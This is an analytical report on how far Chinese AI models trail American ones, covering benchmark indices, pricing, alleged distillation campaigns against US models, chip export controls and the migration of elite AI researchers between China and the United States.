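Chinese models compare better on price. CAISI looked for an American model of similar ability and price to DeepSeek V4 Pro and found only GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% above. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (September 2026) reported that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on the older Artificial Analysis index, at 60% of the price. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but the price lists it used are public.

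The value of this advantage depends on the task. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, argues that open models bring huge savings once they can do a given task, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Buyers who find the top American model too expensive do not have to choose a Chinese one, because American companies also sell cheaper models. On the new Artificial Analysis index, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27 per task, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at $10.04.

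### Objections to CAISI's method

CAISI built PortBench and has not published it, which keeps the questions out of training data but also prevents outsiders from checking whether the tasks are fair. The weighting is also open to dispute. scaling01 objects to the Artificial Analysis index because its makers chose the weights by hand, but CAISI also chose its weights when it counted its five domains equally. In the DeepSeek evaluation, cyber and abstract reasoning had one benchmark each, so each of those benchmarks counted as much as the three mathematics tests combined. DeepSeek V4 Pro did badly on both, which strongly affected its overall result. CAISI also estimated the DeepSeek cyber score from only a subset of the puzzles.

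CAISI's statistical model is cruder than Epoch's because it has no separate term for how sharply each test distinguishes strong models from weak ones. CAISI says it chose this version for its simplicity and predictive performance. Small details of the set-up can also shift results. When CAISI later tested GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, it used a prompt that Z.ai had recommended. Without that prompt, the model's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower.

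CAISI also has an interest in the result, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary presented its 2025 tests of DeepSeek as proof of American dominance. It could favour American models without falsifying anything, just by choosing tests on which they do well. However, it committed to its suite of tests before seeing the results, reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out errors in its set-up, and reported DeepSeek's price advantage. The eight-month figure is also close to the seven-month average from Epoch, which is not a government body. CAISI's interest is a good reason for others to check its private tests, but there is little sign that it has distorted the estimate much.

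Later results from the agency were more favourable to China. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June 2026, was about level overall with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, in December 2025. On cyber tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. On PortBench, however, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, slightly below DeepSeek V4 Pro, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80%.

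### Kimi K3 in July 2026

When Kimi K3 appeared in July, analysts told the South China Morning Post that it could narrow the gap to "weeks", according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). Its developer, Moonshot, published results on 35 benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5, the strongest of the three, on 12. scaling01 noted that 24 of the benchmarks tested vision or work as an agent, and that none tested cyber skills, long documents or serious mathematics. He judged that the results showed Kimi K3 was comparable to American frontier models in coding, but not that it was better overall.

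Estimates of Kimi K3's lag depended heavily on the index. On the Artificial Analysis index of the time, scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. Agent work and short coding problems, which were Kimi K3's strengths, made up 58% of that index. On Epoch's index, he estimated a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, using a score he had worked out himself from early results. Those included FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, where Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

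The joint test by UK AISI and CAISI examined cyber skills, which Moonshot's benchmarks had left out. In one exercise, models tried to break into a simulated company network in a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. In another exercise, models tried to write attacks for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, but Kimi K3 never did.

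British participation makes it harder to dismiss these results as American advocacy, but they have clear limits. The testers ran only a few evaluations because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability is based on the browser test alone. They also switched off some safeguards on the American models to measure their full abilities, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The simulated network had no defenders. The results are good evidence of a large gap in cyber skills in July, but they do not show how many months that gap represents.

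### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the gap in December 2026

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of Kimi K3 with further training, on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. Moonshot deliberately limited the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). This makes the model harder to compare on cyber tasks, because a poor score would no longer show what the company can build.

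The most recent estimate of the lag, from 3 December, is about three months. It comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which used a new index from Artificial Analysis that places older and newer models on one continuous scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, and Claude Fable 5.2 led overall with 368. An earlier American model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's level 93 days before.

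This figure depends heavily on the date chosen, and the same model can be less than two months behind or more than three. Raschka calculated a lag of 64 days on 4 November, when the weights came out, and it then grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared. At the launch on 23 October, it would have been 52 days. Raschka also compared only open-weight models with closed ones, so a stronger closed model from a Chinese company would shorten China's lag.

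Among open-weight models alone, China is ahead. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind the frontier, so Raschka estimates China's lead at about three months.

Kimi K3.1 Pro performs unevenly across the individual tests in the revised Artificial Analysis index. It had the highest score of any model, 67%, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the index's two coding tests. But it scored 45% on research-level physics problems, compared with 72% for GPT-6 Astra, and 34% on the test of scientific research by agents, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra. The other coding test, FrontierCode 2.0, uses private tasks and counts a solution as successful only if the software's maintainers would accept it. No open-weight model scored above 28% on that test, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46%.

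It is less clear whether the gap is closing, though some figures suggest that it is. In Raschka's comparison, DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind when its weights came out in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. Mozilla compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the same work takes a person. It found that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones but improving faster, with task length doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones.

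Other evidence suggests that the gap is not closing. The LessWrong post found that it had been smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1, and scaling01's trend lines never cross on Epoch's index, although they cross in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index. Predictions based on such lines have a poor record so far. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* based its date on the narrowing gap on the Artificial Analysis index, but on that day Raschka's figures showed the best open-weight model 93 days behind. The safest reading is that Chinese labs are improving about as quickly as American labs, since their lag behind a fast-moving frontier has held steady at a few months.

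### Models that developers have not released

These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI notes that the leading closed labs sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and Raschka cautions that labs may have reached a given score earlier with private models. A lag calculated from release dates leaves out the time between when a lab finishes a model and when it releases it. For example, Anthropic launched Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but according to scaling01, employees had been able to use it since 24 February, six weeks earlier.

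Chinese labs also have unreleased models, so published estimates understate the American lead only if American labs wait longer before releasing theirs. scaling01 believes that they do, because they test more thoroughly for safety, and suggests that this could add about a month to the lead. Outsiders cannot check this without knowing when each lab finished its models.

Unreleased models matter more in a race to AGI than in the commercial contest. Customers can only buy what is on sale, so release dates are the right measure of the commercial gap. But a lab racing to AGI can use a private model to speed up its own research months before anyone else sees it. Chinese models may also take longer to match current American models than they took to match earlier ones. In July scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after its launch, with a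 plausible range of about nine to fourteen months. He had to estimate Mythos Preview's score on Epoch's index from other data, and he assumed that Chinese progress would continue on its existing trend.

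## How much does China's progress depend on American chips and models?

A capability lag of a few months does not show whether Chinese labs could keep pace on their own. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide the abilities of Chinese models into two parts. The home-grown part comes from China's own compute, talent and data. The part derived from the United States comes from smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, staff returning from abroad, and Chinese researchers' use of American models in their work.

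In practice, the progress China makes on its own is hard to separate from the progress that depends on American chips and models. A Chinese engineer may test an original idea on rented Nvidia chips or use an American model to write the code. The distinction is still useful because Washington and American companies could cut off much of the second kind. tilmanr and Schaeffer pay particular attention to distillation, which they think plausibly contributes a lot and could be stopped more easily than the rest.

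### The compute gap

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI outspent them by even more, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The comparison leaves out Alibaba and ByteDance, which are much larger, so the national gap could be quite different. Epoch AI says it does not have enough data on labs' total compute budgets.

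The compute used to train a single model is easier to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek R1 took about 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations. It guesses that OpenAI's o1, which R1 nearly matched on some tests, took ten times as many, but calls that figure speculative. The gap in training compute has since grown, but not dramatically. Epoch AI tentatively thinks that the gap in total compute has stayed about the same, and that this is why the capability lag has also stayed about the same.

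The compute gap may soon widen. American labs are about to get data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each and contain millions of chips, while export controls and a weaker domestic chip industry hold Chinese labs back. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, calls China's deficit in computing power "large and growing". Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

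Chinese labs can get around US export controls by smuggling chips or renting them in other countries. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report in The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has also alleged that Moonshot, Kimi's developer, had access to Nvidia's export-controlled GB300 chips. If these reports are right, Kimi K3, which caused alarm in July 2026, depended a good deal on American hardware.

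### How a lab short of compute catches up

A lab with less compute can try to get more out of each operation. A simple way to express the gap between a leader and a follower is:

effective gap = (leader's compute × leader's efficiency) ÷ (follower's compute × follower's efficiency)

If two labs are equally efficient and one has ten times the compute, it has a tenfold advantage. That advantage falls to 2.5 times if only the lab with less compute becomes four times as efficient, but stays tenfold if both do. Epoch AI therefore asks whether each method of saving compute helps poorer labs much more than richer ones.

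The first method is to invent better techniques, and it is the only one that could take a follower past the leader. DeepSeek, for example, invented MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs while running, and GRPO, a way of training by trial and error that uses less compute. A shortage of compute may encourage such work, because a risky experiment wastes less money when training runs are small. But most of a lab's compute goes on experiments, so a lab with more compute can test more ideas. Some inventions also save more compute as training runs get larger. Epoch AI therefore expects labs with more compute to innovate faster.

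A follower can also copy other labs' techniques, and it spends less money on dead ends because it already knows what is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs built their own reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute.

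Copying takes time, however. Even a lab that understood a new technique on the day of its release might need a three-month training run to use it, and the leader would keep improving during that time. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that copying has not freed them from doing their own research. The leader can also copy, especially from labs that publish their work. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models.

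Distillation, the remaining method, favours followers more clearly, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI thinks distillation could make training several times more efficient, though the evidence is patchy. The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only one of the methods its developers used. Epoch AI also points to OpenAI's "mini" models, which are probably several times smaller than the models they were distilled from. When people voted between GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, they preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time.

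A several-fold saving would not make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Epoch AI concludes that labs short of compute probably cannot compete fully at the frontier, though it does not rule out a breakthrough that would change this.

### Why distillation may not carry a follower past the leader

In distillation, researchers often call the stronger model the "teacher" and the model that learns from it the "student". According to CNAS, the teacher can write new training examples for the student, reveal its reasoning steps, remove errors from other training data, or grade the student's attempts at hard problems.

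Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's answers. This takes much less compute than finding those answers by trial and error, which the teacher's developer has already done. The teacher also runs on American hardware, so the Chinese lab can keep its own scarce chips for other work.

Epoch AI gives results for DeepSeek R1 and four smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from it. The sizes in the table include only active parameters, the ones a model uses at each step.

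| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (school mathematics) | GPQA (graduate science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, small | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, very small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

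All four students scored below their teacher on all three tests. The smallest kept most of R1's ability in school mathematics but less than half in competition mathematics and science. Size is less of a problem for Moonshot, because Kimi K3 has trillions of parameters. But even a large student cannot copy a correct answer from a teacher that cannot solve the problem.

A lab also cannot distil a model before its developer lets people use it, and American companies could reserve their best models for themselves or for selected customers. Distilled models may do well on the tests their developers had in mind but worse on other tasks. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's mini models often struggle with tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge.

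But distillation can also prepare a model for progress of its own. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. If it has probability p of solving a problem, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in a thousand tries. In 16 attempts, it has only about a 1.6% chance of producing at least one correct solution to learn from. If distillation raises its success rate to 5%, that chance rises to 56%. The model can then learn from its own successes, including on problems that are hard for its teacher model. A lab can also distil several American models and combine their strengths.

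A lab that distills another lab's model could therefore surpass that model by adding its own reinforcement learning, but this requires a great deal of compute, which distillation was supposed to save. Distillation alone is more useful for staying close to the leading models than for surpassing them.

Some people in China have similar concerns. *Kina har blivit beroende av att kopiera amerikanska AI-modeller* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, has warned that using the method may have bad consequences for China. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University quoted by CNAS, said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts."

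### The American accusations

American accusations became more serious during 2026. In February, OpenAI accused DeepSeek and others of "distillation attacks" in a memo to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, according to testimony by Yusuf Mahmood. In April, Kratsios accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" in a memo reported by Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July, the White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model but also backed open-weight models in general, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

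Two American security agencies and the FBI made the broadest accusation in September. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy, and that the Chinese government is probably aware of it.

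Most of the public figures on distillation come from Anthropic. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded, lists how many exchanges with Claude models Anthropic attributed to each company: more than 28.8 million to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The disclosures cover different periods and describe about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. In September Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026).

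The users' behaviour supports the accusation. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The networks of fake accounts replaced any that Anthropic banned, and one network ran more than 20,000 at once, which an ordinary customer would have little reason to do.

The exact counts are less certain. Many Chinese users reach American models through "transfer stations", which resell access and hide where requests come from. These services mix distillation with ordinary requests for coding or translation, and CNAS says American companies cannot reliably tell the two apart by patterns of use. Some of the exchanges may therefore come from ordinary users. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in restricting its Chinese competitors, though it has better access to the records than anyone else.

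The volume of extracted text is large enough to matter. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the first 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. DeepSeek R1's training by imitation used only about 6.4 billion. If the three companies in Anthropic's report had shared the text equally, each would have received about 8 to 21 times as much as R1 used, according to CNAS's own figures. That is roughly one order of magnitude, although CNAS describes the difference as "orders of magnitude."

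The companies' shares were also unequal. At Lambert's average exchange length, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's imitation data. Anthropic's counts are therefore much stronger evidence about Alibaba and MiniMax than about DeepSeek, although DeepSeek may have used other companies' models more heavily.

A large volume of copied text also doesn't establish that distillation is the "core" of Chinese development. CNAS argues that competitive companies would be making a "remarkable strategic error" if they spent so much on something that did not work. That is a good reason to think distillation helps, but the companies could also have reason to spend that much if it were only a useful supplement.

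### Test results and Chinese replies

Kimi K3's uneven performance may be a sign of distillation. It scored 32.2% on the test of browser attacks described earlier, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Anthropic's filters could explain the gap. They block requests for advanced cyberattacks, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of them. Kimi K3 could then match American models at programming and still be weak at hacking.

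This explanation fits Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2. American agencies accuse Z.ai of distillation too, but CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged less on cyber tasks than it did overall. GLM-5.2 did even worse than Kimi K3 on the browser test, so the results depend on the type of cyber task. Chinese labs may also have focused their limited compute on skills that sell. CNAS makes a similar point about their relative strength in science and software, which could come from either distillation or commercial priorities.

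Chinese responses have mostly questioned American motives. An article published by Fudan University describes the campaign against distillation as a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about China's progress, especially its open-source models. This is somewhat plausible, because Washington was also tightening its chip rules at the time. But the accusations of distillation could be accurate even if American officials found them convenient.

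Distillation is also a standard technique, as its American critics acknowledge. Developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and OpenAI sells tools for it. Chinese developers are accused of using deception to distill American models without permission. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, described this as a breach of the American companies' terms of service, which is a contractual violation. CNAS argues that using fraudulent accounts may also be a crime.

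### How many months is distillation worth?

Measuring directly how much distillation contributes would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data. Outside analysts have neither the model nor the data, and CNAS estimates that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. SCSP uses Epoch AI's index to show the American lead shrinking from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then growing to about 9 by November. But SCSP accepts that such data cannot separate the effect of distillation from that of China's own engineering.

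A rough conversion is possible if efficiency is treated as time. If the effective compute behind the best models grows by a factor g each year, a saving by a factor s is worth:

months = 12 × log(s) ÷ log(g)

For example, if effective compute grew tenfold a year, a threefold saving would be worth about six months and a sixfold saving about nine. If it grew thirtyfold, the same savings would be worth about four and six months. These growth rates are only illustrations, and the formula assumes that distillation improves all abilities equally, which it does not. But the calculation shows that a several-fold saving could be worth about as much time as the entire current lag.

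Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026, but later moved its target to the end of the year. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). This suggests that the safeguards have delayed the model by a month or two at most so far. The delay does not show how much Z.ai would lose if it could no longer use American models at all, because the safeguards made distillation harder without ending it.

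### The November 2026 chip limits

A US Commerce Department rule aimed at Chinese companies renting chips abroad took effect on 19 November. Suppliers need an export licence to send American chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 330 of its newer B200s, according to KIberblick.

That threshold is low for a frontier lab. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and labs often achieve around 40% of that in training. At this rate, 750 chips would need about five months to perform the 4 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025. A training run ten times as large would take more than four years.

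People familiar with the two companies told Reuters that the rule could push GLM-5.5 into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot is more exposed because it rents computing power abroad to train its models. If it lost all that access, the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more, which would delay Kimi K4 until around mid-2027.

This is fairly good evidence that restrictions can slow Chinese labs, but it comes from anonymous sources a week after the rule took effect. Moonshot's delay is a forecast that assumes a complete cut-off. GLM-5.5 was already late, partly because of measures by American companies rather than the government. Chinese labs stayed only a few months behind through years of earlier chip controls, but they could rent chips abroad then, so their record is weak evidence of how they would cope with tighter limits.

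Export controls may instead be pushing China to become self-sufficient. Z.ai has partly switched on its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips, and Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. The shortage of chips may also be encouraging Chinese companies to make their models more efficient. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters but, according to the company, performs like a model with two or three trillion.

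Much of Moonshot's response, however, was to look for other foreign suppliers, which would leave it dependent on foreign technology. Constantin reports that when OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to copy, Moonshot began distilling Google's and Meta's. It has also stepped up efforts to rent computing power in Europe. Z.ai is further along with Chinese hardware, but one person told Reuters that the American rule could delay GLM-5.5. If it does, that would suggest Z.ai's own data centre has not yet replaced its need for foreign chips.

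Each interpretation could be right for a different period. Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese AI is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because China will struggle to expand chip production quickly. After that, China's chances of catching up in chipmaking improve. American labs may pull further ahead in the meantime, since they can run more copies of the best models to speed up their research. The controls would then have a lasting effect even if China eventually made all the chips it needed.

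## Where do AI researchers come from, and where do they work?

China trains more than half of the world's elite AI researchers and employs more of them than the United States does, judging by the authors at the field's leading conference. Chinese graduates also make up a growing share of the elite researchers in the United States. These findings come from a series of counts that began with the 2019 conference.

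### How the counts work

MacroPolo, a think tank, studied a sample of authors from NeurIPS, a conference that accepts about a fifth of submitted papers. It traced them from first degree to graduate school to current job, and used the country of the first degree as a rough guide to where they came from. MacroPolo (2020) assigned researchers to the country where they worked, whatever their employer's nationality, so someone at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing counts as working in China.

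After MacroPolo closed in 2025, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang continued its series in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026. NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors for its 2025 meeting, and Ma and Yang traced the careers of about 40% of those authors. They used the histories that researchers enter on OpenReview, the website that handles the conference's submissions (Stan, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, 2026).

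| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Work in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Work in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Of those with a Chinese first degree, work in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |
| Of those working in the United States, have a Chinese first degree | 27% | 38% | about 42% |

The 2019 figures come from Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), and most of the others come from the Carnegie Endowment. The 38% comes from KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, and the 42% is that figure plus the four-point rise that Ma and Yang report. Published figures for 2022 differ slightly. For example, Sheehan and Zhuang put the American share at 42%, not 46%.

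The earlier editions used small random samples (675 people in 2019), while the new one covers authors with full career histories. If students in China fill in their profiles more carefully than staff at American companies do, the new method exaggerates China's gains. A separate analysis by The Economist found a similar change in where researchers come from, with the share of authors who started out in China rising from 29% in 2019 to 51% in 2025, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). That makes the change in origins fairly certain, but it does not confirm the figures on where people work.

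Conference papers are a poor guide to who builds frontier models. Companies produced more than 90% of notable models in 2025, and Stanford HAI found that the developers of the most capable ones disclose the least about them. The NeurIPS count leaves out OpenAI researchers who publish nothing and most of the engineers who keep thousands of chips working together. Google was the top institution in that count in 2022, but Peking University and Tsinghua University now rank first and second. American companies may have fallen in the ranking partly because they publish less, so the drop in the American share from 46% to 34% probably overstates the loss at the frontier.

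The American share of these researchers fell between 2022 and 2025, but the number of them in the United States almost certainly rose, while China's rose faster. The American number would have risen as long as the total number of authors grew by more than about 35%, and NeurIPS accepted roughly twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022.

Broader counts differ on which country leads. Stanford HAI reports that the United States has more AI researchers and developers than any other country. The research company Digital Science, cited by 凤凰网, counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States. The totals depend heavily on who qualifies as an AI researcher. The United States was still far ahead in 2022 as a place to work for roughly the top 2% of AI researchers, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*.

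### American reliance on Chinese graduates

About two-thirds of the elite researchers working in the United States took their first degree somewhere else. This follows from three of the Carnegie Endowment's figures. Only 13% of all the authors took a first degree in the United States, 89% of those work there, and the country employs 34% of the total:

share of US-based researchers with an American first degree = 0.13 × 0.89 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 34%

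The same calculation for China gives 0.57 × 0.69 ÷ 0.41, so about 96% of the elite researchers in China are home-grown. The United States recruits from around the world, and most heavily from China. Chinese graduates make up about 42% of the elite researchers in the United States, more than American graduates do.

This reliance has increased even though Chinese graduates have become much less likely to work in America. In 2019, 56% of authors with a Chinese first degree were at American institutions. The 2025 figures imply that about 25% were. The United States could become more dependent on a smaller share of these graduates because China was training so many more people. In 2020 Chinese universities awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering, compared with about 500,000 in the United States.

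There is less evidence from the leading labs, and it is more mixed. The Economist found that 15% of the people credited on GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university. That is well below the NeurIPS figure of 42%, perhaps because the credits for a commercial model include many people who are not researchers. A leaked list suggested that half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China, but that was a small, hand-picked group. Chinese graduates are clearly important to American labs, though the NeurIPS figure may overstate their share of the staff.

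China has had little success in recruiting foreign AI researchers. It has introduced a visa for scientists and offers generous grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). But the Carnegie Endowment found 30 Chinese-trained researchers in the United States for every American-trained one in China, down from 46 in 2022. The ratio leaves out Chinese researchers who studied in America and went home, so it does not measure the return flow that worries many American officials.

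The Carnegie Endowment also reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures seem to measure migration over whole careers rather than during a single year, because they closely match the difference between the number of authors who work in each country and the number who earned their first degree there. A country could therefore keep a large net gain for years after new arrivals had slowed.

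### How many have left the United States

Sheehan and Zhuang ran the most direct test of whether Chinese researchers are leaving the United States. They went back to MacroPolo's 2019 sample, which included 100 people who had earned an undergraduate degree in China and were working or studying at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

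With only 100 people in the group, the true rate of departure to China could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. Even the high end would be far from a mass departure. The range also fits earlier evidence from CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, which found that through 2018, nine in ten Chinese nationals who completed AI doctorates in the United States stayed for at least five years.

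But ten departures can matter a great deal, depending on who leaves. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot in 2023. His company's Kimi K3 caused the alarm of July 2026. Another returnee founded a company, two took senior posts at large technology firms, and five became professors at leading Chinese universities.

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, studied people who had already worked on a successful Chinese model. They looked up everyone credited on DeepSeek's first five papers in OpenAlex, a public database of research publications, and found past employers or universities for 201 of them. More than half, 111, had only ever been affiliated with Chinese institutions. Another 49 had some American affiliation, though for 31 of those it lasted just one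 year.

The Hoover Institution extended the study in June 2026 to seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. The update concludes that the United States has trouble keeping the researchers it trains.

The Hoover figures provide almost no evidence of how many Chinese researchers in America return to China, because the figures cover people who write papers for a Chinese company, and those people are very likely to live in China. A study of retention has to start with everyone who came to the United States and count how many left, as Sheehan and Zhuang did. The Hoover figures are better evidence that China can staff a frontier laboratory mostly with people who have never worked or studied abroad.

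Some of the career histories also look wrong. The American affiliations in the 2025 study include Boston Children's Hospital, a cancer centre and the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen, all unlikely employers for people who build language models. The study also shows Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, moving repeatedly between China and the United States, although published accounts describe a career in China. OpenAlex has probably merged some authors with other scientists of the same name. Such errors would make some people who never left China appear to have worked abroad, so the home-grown share may be even higher than the study found, and the number of returnees lower.

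### Why fewer are arriving

New arrivals have fallen much more clearly than departures have risen. Stanford HAI found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States dropped by 89% between 2017 and 2025, and by 80% in the last year alone. For every 100 who moved in 2017, about 55 moved in 2024 and 11 in 2025, so about half of the decline came in the last year.

Such a sudden fall could be a response to American policy in 2025. It could also be partly an artefact, because career databases often record a move only when the person next publishes or updates a profile. The next edition should show whether the 2025 figure holds up. Fortune (2026) notes that more AI researchers were still entering the United States than leaving.

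Visa policy is one cause of the longer decline. In June 2020 President Trump barred graduate students and researchers with ties to Chinese institutions that the government linked to China's military. Ma wants the order revoked because American progress relies heavily on Chinese talent. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long delays for Chinese students renewing visas from 2018 on, which left them unsure whether they could finish their degrees. Some Chinese engineers also told them that customs officials had confiscated and searched electronic devices.

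More recent measures make hiring from abroad expensive. In September 2025, Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers, and his administration has since proposed a fee of $103,265. A frontier lab that pays its researchers millions can afford this more easily than a university or a small company. The fee cannot explain much of the change in the Carnegie Endowment's count, because papers for NeurIPS 2025 were due that May.

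Many Chinese researchers enter the United States as doctoral students, and federal research grants pay for many doctoral places. In 2025 the administration cancelled grants at several leading universities and asked Congress to cut the budget of the National Science Foundation, a major funder of computer science, by more than half. Congress later rejected most of that cut. The talent counts do not yet show how these actions affected AI, because a student who turned down a place in 2025 would normally have taken some years to publish at NeurIPS.

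Chinese companies have meanwhile become much more attractive employers. Ma called the industry that includes DeepSeek and Moonshot "formidable" and pointed to its pay, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). Chinese AI and chip companies also give employees shares to keep them. Ten years ago an ambitious graduate usually had to go abroad to work on the best models, but now many can do so in Beijing or Hangzhou. These better jobs would have kept more people in China even if American visa rules had stayed the same, though nobody has worked out how much each cause contributed.

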